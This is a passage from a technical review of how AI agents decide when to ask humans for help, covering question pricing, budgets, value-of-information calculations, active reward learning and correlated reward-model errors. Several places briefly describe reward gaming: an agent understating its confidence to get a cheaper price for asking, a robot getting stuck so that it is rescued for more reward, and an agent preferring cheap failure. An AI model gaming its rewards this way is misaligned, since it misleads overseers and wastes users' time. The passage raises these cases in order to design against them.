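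Since users would choose different values of α, Danesh and colleagues score each policy at six values and take the area under the curve. The policies do not receive α as an input, so a policy's average score falls linearly as α rises, and the area reflects its score at a mid-range price. Two policies can therefore tie even though one is better at low prices and the other at high ones. A designer who knows the price should compare policies at that price.

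The benchmark is demanding because the agent trains without the expert, on tasks it can master, and then faces harder or unfamiliar ones with the expert available. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test so that they can choose a policy without access to it. A deliberately undertrained agent stands in for the struggling agent, and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. They trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies, using 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot-manipulation tasks.

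Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence did better in 10 environments than a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar situations. To see how much the methods could improve, Danesh and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the real expert, which a designer could not normally do. Generating the candidate policies this way brought large improvements in 10 environments. Using the real test instead of the simulated one to choose among the existing candidates made little difference.

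A confidence threshold alone is therefore not enough to achieve the best performance at a given price. Random handovers performed well, which suggests that the confidence signals often carried little information about where the expert would help. If so, changing the price alters how often such an agent asks without making it much better at choosing when to ask. The benchmark uses simulated experts and a fixed price, and it excludes environments where the researchers could not build a suitable undertrained agent.

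### Prices and budgets

Often nobody knows what an interruption costs, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the cost of abstaining is hard to define in some applications. One alternative it studies is to have the classifier answer as many cases as possible while keeping its error rate on those cases below a target. Another is to limit how often the agent may use the action. A user can set a limit of ten questions a day, for example, without knowing the cost of each one.

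A limit and a price are closely related. Let R be the task score, N the number of questions and B the budget. The designer wants to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of N at or below B. The standard method is to subtract a penalty for exceeding the budget and maximise

E[R] − c(E[N] − B).

Since cB does not depend on what the agent does, this is the same as training it on R − cN, with a price of c per question. The number c is a Lagrange multiplier. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the economists' term, shadow price. It is how much the score would rise if the budget grew by one question. If the agent would stay within the budget even without a price, a larger budget would not raise the score, so the right price is zero.

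*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) proves that when a classifier may abstain on at most a fixed share of its inputs, the best rule is the same as the best rule under some fixed price for abstaining, except when many cases tie at the threshold.

When many cases are tied in value, a fixed price alone may not produce the intended number of questions. Suppose an answer is worth 0.5 for each of five folders, 0.25 for each of twenty and 0.05 for each of five more. Any price between 0.25 and 0.5 produces five questions, but a price just below 0.25 produces 25, so no price alone meets a budget of fifteen. The solution is to set the price at 0.25 and have the assistant ask about each of the twenty tied folders with probability one half, which gives fifteen questions on average. A language model that reports 90 per cent confidence for almost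 everything creates the same kind of tie, and a small change in price can then make its number of questions jump.

The designer still has to find the price that fits the budget. Min and colleagues find it before training the policy that requests help. They collect one set of episodes with help at random moments and use these to estimate how each state leads to the next. Then they choose a trial price and compute the best policy and its expected number of requests. If that number is too high they raise the price, and if it is too low they lower it. Each trial takes minutes and needs no further help. In their tests, the resulting policies used roughly one intervention per task and did about as well as a system that used help at every step, or about eight times per task.

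The alternative is to adjust the price during training. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a coding model with seven billion parameters on programming tasks whose instructions they had taken from a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete specifications. A second model answered its questions. After each batch of tasks, they updated the price by the rule

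c ← clip(c + η(q̄ − d), 0, c_max),

where q̄ is the average number of questions per task in the batch, d is the budget and η sets how fast the price moves. The clip function keeps the price between zero and a maximum. With η = 0.1, a budget of 0.75 and a price of 0.20, a batch that averages 1.15 questions raises the price to 0.24. A batch that averages 0.55 lowers it to 0.18. They counted individual questions, not messages.

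| Budget (questions per task) | Questions asked | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% (two runs) |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 (better run) | 76.4% and 77.8% |

At budgets of 0 and 0.25, the model did worse than before training. Above 1.0, the price stayed near zero and the results stopped improving. Even then, the model did not ask constantly, presumably because another answer rarely helped. The model got better at coding in those runs even though questions were practically free, so much of the improvement came from ordinary training and not from the pricing. The two runs at a budget of 0.5 differ by 3.6 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

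In these runs, Rajput and Vogelstein rescale the training signals for the score and for the questions to the same spread before combining them. A price of 0.2 is therefore a relative weight between the two signals, not a number of tests passed, and a designer cannot put it into the break-even formula. Before comparing a learned price with a user's time, a designer should check for this kind of rescaling.

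A budget on the average also allows very uneven use. An agent that asks ten questions in one task and none in the next nine has an average of one. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, instead limit the share of episodes that exceed the budget. If p̂ is that share in a batch, δ the share they will tolerate and β the step size, they update the multiplier by

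λ ← [λ + β(p̂ − δ)]₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Here λ is the multiplier for going over budget at all, however far. They keep a separate multiplier for each size of budget, because otherwise the agent could break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. They also cap the price so that a success over budget never scores less than a failure within it. Without the cap, an agent might learn that failing cheaply is better than succeeding at some extra expense. With it, the price may stop rising while the agent still exceeds the budget too often, so the method no longer guarantees the limit.

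The study's budgets covered steps, software calls and generated text, not questions to people, but its comparison of eleven training objectives is still informative. The learned price alone fell on average 7.5 percentage points short of the best method at each budget. A simpler rule, which gives no reward to any episode that goes over budget, fell 3.3 points short. With the learned price, if every attempt at a task goes over budget, all of them get the same penalty, so the agent cannot learn from it which was better. Adding a second penalty that grew with the amount over budget reduced the shortfall to 2.9 points, the smallest in the study. Cutting episodes off at the budget during training left a shortfall of 7.6 points. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, and no method always stayed within its budget, so a strict limit on questions still needs software to enforce it.

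### Pricing advice from a stronger model

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, put these pieces together in a system called ARIA. A cheap language model carries out a task, and a small separate controller decides at certain points whether to request advice from a stronger model. The cheap model remains in charge and may ignore the advice, so this is asking and not deferring. The controller learns from the return

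G = Y − κN,

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations and κ is the price of each.

The paper sets κ by dividing the average cost of one consultation by the average cost per task of consulting at every opportunity, then multiplying by a weight w. In its software-engineering tests, these costs were $0.049 and $0.166. With w = 0.1, the price is 0.1 × 0.049/0.166, or about 0.029, so a consultation is worth making if it raises the chance of success by at least about 3 percentage points. The weight sets the total penalty for consulting at every opportunity, here about a tenth of the reward for solving a task.

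Many reinforcement-learning systems discount later rewards, but ARIA does not. Discounting would shrink the benefit of early advice but not its price, because the agent pays for advice at once and is rewarded for success only at the end. Suppose advice raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points and each step discounts the future by 10 per cent. Ten steps before the end, the benefit counts as 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.017, less than the price of 0.029. One step before the end, it counts as 0.045, more than the price. The agent would learn to wait even if advice were just as useful at the start.

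The controller sorts each situation into one of 24 states, based on how far the task has progressed, whether the last step produced an error and whether the advisor has already helped. For each state it records the average return after asking and after staying silent, and once trained it picks the action with the higher average. The tests covered software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) and customer service (τ²-bench), with at most four consultations per task. The table gives the success rate and the total cost of the test.

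| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| Advice at random points | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| Advice at every point, up to four | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
| ARIA | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |
| Strong model alone | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |

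ARIA closed between 44 and 81 per cent of the gap between the two models at less than half the cost of the stronger one. On software repairs, it asked about as often as the random method (2.8 times per task against 2.5), but its solve rate was 20 points higher. When the cheaper model decided whether to consult the stronger one, it asked about 0.4 times per task, mostly in the final third of the task.

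Part of ARIA's lead over constant advice comes from the cap of four consultations. An agent that asks at every opportunity uses them up early, whereas ARIA made more than half of its requests on software repairs just before submitting the result. With a cap of ten, constant advice solved about 55 per cent of the software repairs, more than ARIA did, but used nearly twice as many consultations. On customer service tasks, raising the cap made constant advice less successful.

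For the software repairs, Sowietzki and colleagues also raised the weight w from 0.10 to 0.35 and 0.50. Consultations fell from 2.78 to 2.03 and 1.55 per task, as expected at a higher price, and success fell from 48.0 to 34.0 and 29.3 per cent. But at w = 0.35, which sets the price of a consultation at about 0.103, the new policy did worse than the original would have. Its return was 0.340 − 0.103 × 2.03 = 0.13, compared with 0.480 − 0.103 × 2.78 = 0.19 for the original. The researchers had calculated the new policies from episodes recorded at the original price instead of training again, and with only 50 test tasks, some of the difference may be chance. A designer who changes the price should therefore also score the old policy at the new price, and keep it if it does better.

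## Working out what an answer is worth when the reward is uncertain

A price makes an agent ask selectively only if some answers are worth more than the price and others less, so the designer must estimate what an answer is worth. When the agent is unsure what the user wants, that estimate depends on how the answer would change what the agent does.

Suppose the agent has several candidate reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and gives each a probability wᵢ. If it acts without asking, the best it can do on average is

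V = maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(a),

the average reward of its best action a. After an answer y it revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses again, which gives a new value V_y. The value of information of a question is

VOI = Σ_y P(y)·V_y − V,

and the agent should ask when this is greater than the price. The formula comes from decision theory in the 1960s.

### Delete or archive

The assistant has found a folder of old drafts. Deleting it is worth +10 if the user would be glad to see the drafts gone, as most users would, and −40 if the user treasures them. The assistant estimates a 10 per cent chance that this user treasures them. Archiving the folder is worth 4 in either case.

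Deleting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average, so the assistant deletes if it doesn't ask. If it asks and the answer is always right, it deletes nine times in ten and archives otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. A perfect answer is therefore worth 9.4 − 5 = 4.4.

If the answer is right only 80 per cent of the time, the user says "go ahead" with probability 0.74, made up of 0.72 where deleting is fine and 0.02 where it isn't. Deleting after that answer contributes 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4. The user says "keep them" with probability 0.26, and the assistant then archives, which adds 0.26 × 4 = 1.04. The total is 7.44, so the answer is worth 2.44.

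A much worse bad case does not make asking much more valuable, because the assistant can archive instead of deleting. If deleting treasured drafts is worth −400, deleting averages −31, so the assistant archives, for 4. A perfect answer still brings the average to 9.4, so it is worth 5.4, only 1 more than before. That value comes entirely from letting the assistant delete in the 90 per cent of cases where deleting is better by 6, so the answer would still be worth 5.4 if the bad case were −4,000.

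For a fallible user, the higher stakes can even make the answer worth less:

| How often the answer is right | Value when the bad case is −40 | Value when the bad case is −400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.40 | 5.40 |
| 95% | 3.91 | 3.11 |
| 90% | 3.42 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 2.44 | 0 |

With a user who is right 80 per cent of the time, "go ahead" leaves a chance of harm of nearly 3 per cent. With harm scored at −400, that risk is too high, so the assistant archives whatever the user says and asking is a waste of time. Asking is only worthwhile if the user's answer is right more than 88 per cent of the time.

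### When disagreement matters

A reward model ensemble supplies the candidate reward functions directly. With three models, each can count as a candidate with probability one third. It is tempting to skip the calculation and have the agent ask whenever the models' scores vary a lot, but this can go badly wrong. Here are the scores for two folders:

| | Folder A: delete | Folder A: archive | Folder B: delete | Folder B: archive |
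|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −30 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The three models give folder A very different scores, and the gap between the two actions ranges from 3 to 31. But archiving scores higher under all three, so finding out which model is right would not change the decision and is worth 0. For folder B, the scores are close together, but the best action depends on which model is right. Archiving has the higher average score, 4.67 to 4.33, while an assistant that knew the right model would average 5.33, so the answer is worth 0.67. An agent that asks when the variance is high would ask about A and not about B.

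Adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores doesn't change the value of information, so constant offsets between models don't matter. Doubling one model's scores does change it, so the designer must put the models and the penalty for asking on a common scale. The designer also has to specify what the user would reply if each model were right, because a real reply won't directly identify the correct model. If two models predict the same reply, the question can't distinguish between them.

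An answer can be valuable without changing the agent's beliefs if it grants permission. According to Tang and colleagues, an answer has positive information value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions.

Current language models are poor at telling useful facts from useless ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark called Ask2Decide, with 43 planning tasks in which somebody else holds facts that are missing from the agent's records. One task is to choose the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and an agent that doesn't know whether that price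 has changed can end up 9.3 per cent short of the best result even with the safest plan.

Many of the facts that change the best plan are paired with a fact of the same form about another object that does not change it. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that did not. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 per cent of tasks when they had to find the missing facts themselves, and on 5 to 28 per cent when they were given all the facts at the start.

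A robot can apply the same test to its route. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, simulated an explorer that photographs places such as coral reefs and can send only some of its pictures to a scientist, who labels each one interesting or not. For each unlabelled picture, the robot works out whether a label would change its path and how much better the new path would be. Depending on the bandwidth, this method collected up to 17 per cent more pictures of interest than the next-best way of choosing what to send. The robot ended up with a worse model of the scientist's interests than one that sent the most informative pictures, but once a mission is under way, collecting interesting pictures matters more than having the better model.

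### Estimating the value with a language model

An assistant that works in ordinary language has no list of reward functions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, requiring no training, in which the language model produces the formula's inputs. The model assigns probabilities to possible user intentions, proposes some questions with a limited set of answers, predicts how a user with each intention would reply, and re-estimates the probabilities after each predicted reply. The software then applies the formula and subtracts the penalty for asking.

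They compared this with asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, and with asking a fixed number of questions. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing flights and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and a confidence threshold doesn't reflect that difference unless somebody retunes it.

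Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, put the calculation inside an assistance game, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. The agent learns about the reward and acts on it as parts of a single problem, with no separate phase for trying to learn everything about the user. Under their method, REVOIR, the agent asks only if the estimated net value of asking is higher than that of acting at once.

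In one test, the agent cooked in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. Each question reduced the reward by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference gives 1, so this penalty did little to limit REVOIR's questions. REVOIR mostly stopped asking because it estimated that further answers would barely help.

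The game also covers users who correct the agent after it has acted. In a question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when corrections were possible, because answering wrongly and being corrected often gave it as much information as asking a question. The alternatives tested asked more. An assistant can rely on later correction when it archives a folder, but not when it permanently deletes one.

These results all come from simulated users, and the estimates depend on the language model's guesses about what people want and how they would reply. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is short-sighted. An Ask2Decide task about planning shared rides shows why this matters. A 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an agent that knows only the written records, so an agent that values each question separately would see no reason to ask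 about it. Once the agent knows the other hidden facts, however, not knowing about the limit can make its result 14 per cent worse.

### Paying to see a reward

Looking only one question ahead works worst when each answer provides little evidence. Ratings of finished work are an example, since one good rating rarely settles which way of working is best. Active reinforcement learning, in which an agent gives up an amount c to observe its reward, is the main theoretical treatment of this case.

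Krueger and colleagues start with a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among the same few actions, each with an unknown average reward. The agent tries to minimise

Regret = E[Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent paid to see that reward and 0 if it did not. Unseen rewards still count.

The usual ways of exploring fail here. One is optimism, the method that sent the agent in the corridor to the small coin. Another is Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and plans for that world. Both methods plan as if a guess were known to be true, and in a known world, paying c to see a reward only loses c, so the agent can't use either method to decide when to pay. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*,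 add that standard value-learning methods have the same problem. For any action, the learned value of taking it and looking at the reward is always lower than that of taking it without looking, so the agent learns not to look.

With a fixed price and a known number of rounds, the best strategy in a bandit is to pay for a while and then stop for good, though deciding when to stop is hard. Once the agent skips a payment, it has no reason to resume, because it faces the next round with the same information and less time to use it.

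Suppose the assistant can file documents by date, which it knows satisfies the user 60 per cent of the time, or by project, which it has barely tried. Its belief about filing by project is equivalent to having seen two successes and three failures, so it estimates a 40 per cent chance of satisfying the user that way. One good rating would raise the estimate to 50 per cent and a second to 57, both still below 60, so the assistant would continue to file by date. A third would raise it to 62.5 per cent, and the assistant would switch.

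No single rating can change the decision, so a one-step estimate values a rating at zero and the assistant never asks for one. The chance of three good ratings in a row, however, is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.57, or about 11 per cent. If 1,000 documents remain and each success is worth 1, switching after three good ratings would gain about 25. Trying the alternative until the first bad rating or the third good one is therefore worth about 2.9, minus about 0.25 for the documents the assistant files worse along the way. This plan needs only 1.6 ratings on average, so it is worthwhile at any price up to about 1.6 per rating.

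Working out the best plan exactly takes far too much computation for realistic numbers of rounds, so Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of observations in a row that it would take for the second-best action to overtake the best. It also estimates how much it would lose over the remaining rounds by committing to the current favourite now. It pays when

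c·m < α × (that loss),

where α is a setting for how readily it pays. At a price of 2 and an m of 5, with α at 1, the agent keeps paying only while committing would lose it more than 10. In simulations of 10,000 rounds at prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better across the two prices and was not very sensitive to α.

### Which rewards to pay for

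In a task with many steps, the agent also has to choose which situations to ask about. An answer about a situation it can't avoid won't help it decide what to do. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing what that position is worth can't improve anyone's play. Likewise, if every way of tidying the desktop begins by listing the files, a rating of that step is useless to the assistant.

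Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate the value of knowing each reward separately, and set the number of times to observe it at

N = k·E·VOI/c.

E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the gain per episode from knowing a reward exactly, and k sets how readily the agent observes rewards. If VOI is 0.02, 1,000 episodes remain, the price per observation is 2 and k is 1, the agent observes the reward 10 times. VOI is zero for a step the agent can't avoid, so the agent never observes that step's reward.

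Rearranging the formula gives N·c = k·E·VOI, so at k = 1 the observations use up everything the agent expects to gain from them. The formula also assumes exact knowledge of the reward, which a few noisy observations don't provide. A designer should probably set k well below 1.

There are two ways to calculate VOI. One compares the current agent with the same agent plus the missing reward. The other gives the agent every other reward and measures what it loses by lacking this one. The second can detect facts like the 25-minute limit, which matter only in combination with others.

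The experiments used k = 1 and three small worlds: a simple chain, a grid, and a long Y whose path forks only at the end. The value-based rules did best in the Y because they ignored the unavoidable steps before the fork. In the chain and the grid, simulating several numbers of observations per step and picking the most profitable worked better. The value-based agents earned more reward in those two worlds but spent too much on observing it. At the high price, never paying to observe rewards did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these tests as a rigorous evaluation.

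### Planning several questions ahead

Schulze and Evans make the agent's beliefs part of the state, so asking a question moves the agent to a new state in which it knows more. A planner can then search for the best sequence of actions and questions. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and runs more simulations of the promising ones. With unlimited simulations, it finds the best possible policy.

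With a realistic number of simulations, an existing version of the search asked far too few questions. After a simulated question, it continued with a crude policy that did not use the answer, so questions looked worthless. The agent therefore collected little data from which to improve that policy. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, avoids this problem by letting the simulated agent learn within each simulation and by averaging several simulations before it judges a question.

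On a two-action bandit with success rates of 20 and 80 per cent and 0.5 deducted for each question, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible score when it had more than 15 rounds. The older search did little better than choosing at random. BAMCP++ needed a great many simulations, though. With 15 rounds, even after 100,000 simulations, it wrongly favoured not asking on the first round, because asking is worthwhile only if the agent plays almost perfectly afterwards.

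The table shows average scores on larger problems. The simplest method, First-N, asks to see an action's reward the first N times the agent takes that action in a given situation. In the "late fork" tasks only the final choice matters, while in the "early fork" tasks the first choice determines everything that follows.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
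| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

Planning ahead beat First-N on the random problems but did worse on the longest ones, where the same 200,000 simulations had to cover a far larger tree. First-N makes some unnecessary queries early on, but over 50 episodes it has time to make up the loss. All the rewards were also about equally noisy, so one value of N suited every action. For a long task with similar decisions, asking about the first few cases of each kind may be good enough.

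### Bounds instead of probabilities

All of these methods need probabilities for the candidate rewards, and a designer may have no good basis for them. The method in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) needs only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. For each policy, it finds the reward function within those bounds under which the policy falls furthest short of the best policy for that function. This shortfall is the policy's maximum regret, and the agent picks the policy with the smallest one.

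In the drafts example, deleting has a maximum regret of 44, because archiving would have been 44 better if the user treasured the drafts. Archiving has a maximum regret of 6. An agent that minimizes maximum regret therefore archives, although deleting is better on average at the original probabilities.

The agent then asks yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so that each answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, it weights each range by how often that reward comes up under either its own policy or the rival policy that could outperform its own by the most, then picks the reward with the largest weighted range. It doesn't ask about rewards in situations that neither policy reaches, however wide their ranges are.

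On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty remained. Asking about the widest range without the weighting removed far more uncertainty, leaving 15.6 per cent, but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12 per cent of the combinations.

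Regan and Boutilier do not price their questions, but their measure, the smallest maximum regret, helps a designer who does. Whatever the true probabilities, a perfect answer can't be worth more than this on average. In the example the limit is 6, and the answers were worth 4.4 and 5.4. Once the limit falls below the price of a question, the agent can stop asking without estimating any probabilities. This guarantee fails if the true reward lies outside the bounds or the user answers wrongly. The exact calculation is practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation was off by well under 10 per cent on average.

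### Caution without an answer

An agent can also respond to uncertainty by acting cautiously. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called k-of-N optimisation, a version of which also made the plant-watering robot careful around unfamiliar plants. The algorithm draws N reward functions from an ensemble, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, improves the policy against those, and repeats. It optimises the ordinary average when k equals N, and something close to the worst case when k = 1 and N = 20.

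With this method, a draw of 20 reward functions for the drafts has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one in which the user treasures them. In that case, deleting appears to be worth about −34, so the agent archives the drafts.

The main experiment trained agents on pictures of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned a reward of 1, naming it wrongly earned 0, and an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. Asking for help brought no answer, so this report counts it as abstaining. The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothing and of letters, which the agents had never seen.

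An agent with a single reward model chose help on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 agent chose it on 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of the letters, but on only 2 per cent of ordinary digits. All the reward models had learned that help was worth 0.25, while they disagreed about everything else, so the agent could treat help as safe without being told. These figures are for planning one picture at a time. When the agent needed one policy for all the pictures at once, it chose help on only 29 per cent of the clothing and 6 per cent of the letters, because the reward functions that were worst for the whole set were not the worst for each picture.

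In a variation, help was available only when a signal appeared in the input, and choosing it at other times brought a penalty. Without the signal, the cautious agents never chose help and instead made the guesses with the smallest penalties for being wrong.

This kind of caution can stop an agent from asking when it should. Suppose asking about the drafts gets a perfect answer but lowers the reward by 3. The cautious assistant archives and gets 4, whereas one that asks averages 9.4 − 3 = 6.4. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has the same limitation. It lowers an action's score when the reward models or the human annotators disagree about it, which steers the agent towards safer actions without resolving the disagreement. A designer who combines pessimism with an ask action should calculate the value of asking before applying the pessimism, or the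 agent may choose the safe option every time.

### Models that are wrong together

Every method in this section estimates an answer's value from the agent's own uncertainty. If all the reward models in an ensemble confidently make the same mistake, the estimate is zero. Suppose every model scores deleting the drafts at +10, but one user in ten would rate it −40. An answer is actually worth 4.4, but the agent calculates 0 and deletes the drafts without asking. Lowering the penalty for asking doesn't help, because even with no penalty, asking looks no better to the agent than acting.

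This happened on a small scale with the pictures of letters. When the 1-of-20 agent did not choose help, the letter typically resembled a digit, such as o, s or z. The models had all learned from the same digits and applied what they learned to letters in the same way. When trained on only 1 per cent of the digits, the models had not learned that help reliably gives a reward of 0.25, and the extra caution disappeared.

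*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related problem in training models to reason. A measure of uncertainty based on one model's repeated answers falls to zero as the model grows confident, whether the question is easy or merely fits the model's biases. The paper proposes comparing models with different architectures and sampling settings instead. This should catch more mistakes than comparing near-copies, but the new measure is also zero when all the models agree.

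Sending only the uncertain cases to a better judge leaves the same gap, because the reward model still decides the cases it is confident about, including any it gets wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, pass a comparison between two responses to an expensive language model when the reward model is unsure. This did significantly better than consulting the expensive model on randomly chosen comparisons at the same cost.

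A designer can partly close this gap by having software ask the user about a small random share of the cases where the models agree. If users contradict the models in 3 of 100 such checks, the assistant can treat the models as 97 per cent reliable when they agree. Asking about the drafts is then worth 0.03 × 44 = 1.32, and the assistant will ask at any lower price. Rare disasters are harder to find this way. If the models are all wrong together once in 1,000 cases, 100 checks have a 90 per cent chance of finding no such error.

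## Varying the price with stakes, uncertainty and human workload

If the price of asking is fixed, it is the same for a question about a folder of old screenshots as for one about the only copy of a contract. Lowering the price when a mistake would be serious or the agent is unsure counts those factors twice, because both already make an answer more valuable to the agent. Better reasons to vary the price are that the agent may misjudge what an answer is worth and that the human's time is worth more at some moments than at others.

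### Counting stakes and uncertainty twice

Suppose a question costs 1, an error costs 10 and the user always answers correctly. An agent that is 95 per cent sure expects to lose 0.5 by acting, which is less than the price of asking, so it should act. If an error costs 100, the agent expects to lose 5 by acting, so it should ask. The larger loss changes the decision, and the designer does not have to change the price of asking.

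Suppose the designer also divides the price of asking by the size of the loss. For an error with a loss of 10, the price falls from 1 to 0.1, and the agent that is 95 per cent sure asks. The question takes 1 unit of the user's time to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)L > c, where p is the probability that the agent is right, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of a question. At a price of c/L, the agent asks when (1 − p)L² > c. In this example, the break-even confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the agent wastes the user's time whenever its confidence lies between the two.

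A discount for uncertainty has the same flaw and a second one, because the estimate of uncertainty usually comes from the agent. Suppose the price of asking is 0.4 but drops to 0.1 when the agent's stated confidence is below 80 per cent. An agent that is really 97 per cent sure, facing an error of 10, expects to lose 0.3 by acting, so it acts rather than ask at the full price. If it states 79 per cent instead, the price of asking falls to 0.1, which is 0.2 less than the expected loss from acting. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it will push the stated confidence down.

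The same thing can happen with any condition the agent can bring about. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot gets a reward of 1 for a step that enlarges the area it has covered. If it calls for help and the human's intervention then enlarges the area, it gets between 6 and 11. Under this formula, the robot can get more reward by getting stuck and being rescued than by exploring steadily.

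One remedy is to score the stated confidence separately with a proper scoring rule, though dropping the discount is simpler. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent does best on average by stating what it believes. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the agent was right, 0 if not). The agent above expects a penalty of 0.029 if it states 97 per cent and 0.062 if it states 79. Because the difference is only 0.032, the designer would have to multiply the penalty by more than six to outweigh the 0.2 gained from the discount. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) derives the scoring rule from the task itself, so that the score for a belief is the value of the action it implies.

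Uncertainty can also enter through the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* already lowers the value of actions whose reward is disputed, so a price discount for the same disagreement would count it twice. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this double counting by deducting the cost of asking separately.

### When a variable price is justified

A discount on asking can correct an agent that is known to be overconfident. Suppose an assistant claims 99 per cent confidence about deletions, but records show it is right only 90 per cent of the time. If a wrong deletion carries a penalty of 20, the assistant values an answer at 0.2 when the answer is really worth 2. It never asks at a price of 1, but it does at 0.1. Because the discount is based on past deletions, the assistant can't get it by sounding doubtful.

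Lowering the price of asking can also make up for a loss that the reward leaves out. If the training environment gives the same penalty for losing a contract as for misfiling a screenshot, the assistant has no reason to treat them differently. A lower price for asking before deletions will make it more careful. Correcting the reward is better where possible, because a low price helps only when somebody is there to answer. An assistant that has learned the true loss will also leave the folder alone when nobody is available.

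The price of asking should vary with the cost to the human. This involves no double counting, because the agent's estimate of the answer's value doesn't include that cost. For example, a question disrupts someone more during a meeting than an hour later, and the estimate doesn't reflect the difference. But the agent has to be able to observe whatever the price depends on. If the price rises during meetings and the assistant can't see the calendar, it can learn only to ask less often in general.

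### Computing a threshold from the stakes

Some systems ignore stakes when deciding whether to ask. In *When to ASK* (2026), a trained navigation agent consults a language model when the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold. The designers choose this threshold from the uncertainty they observed in training. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a level of uncertainty that is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. Designers can allow for this by setting a lower threshold for irreversible actions, without changing the price of asking.

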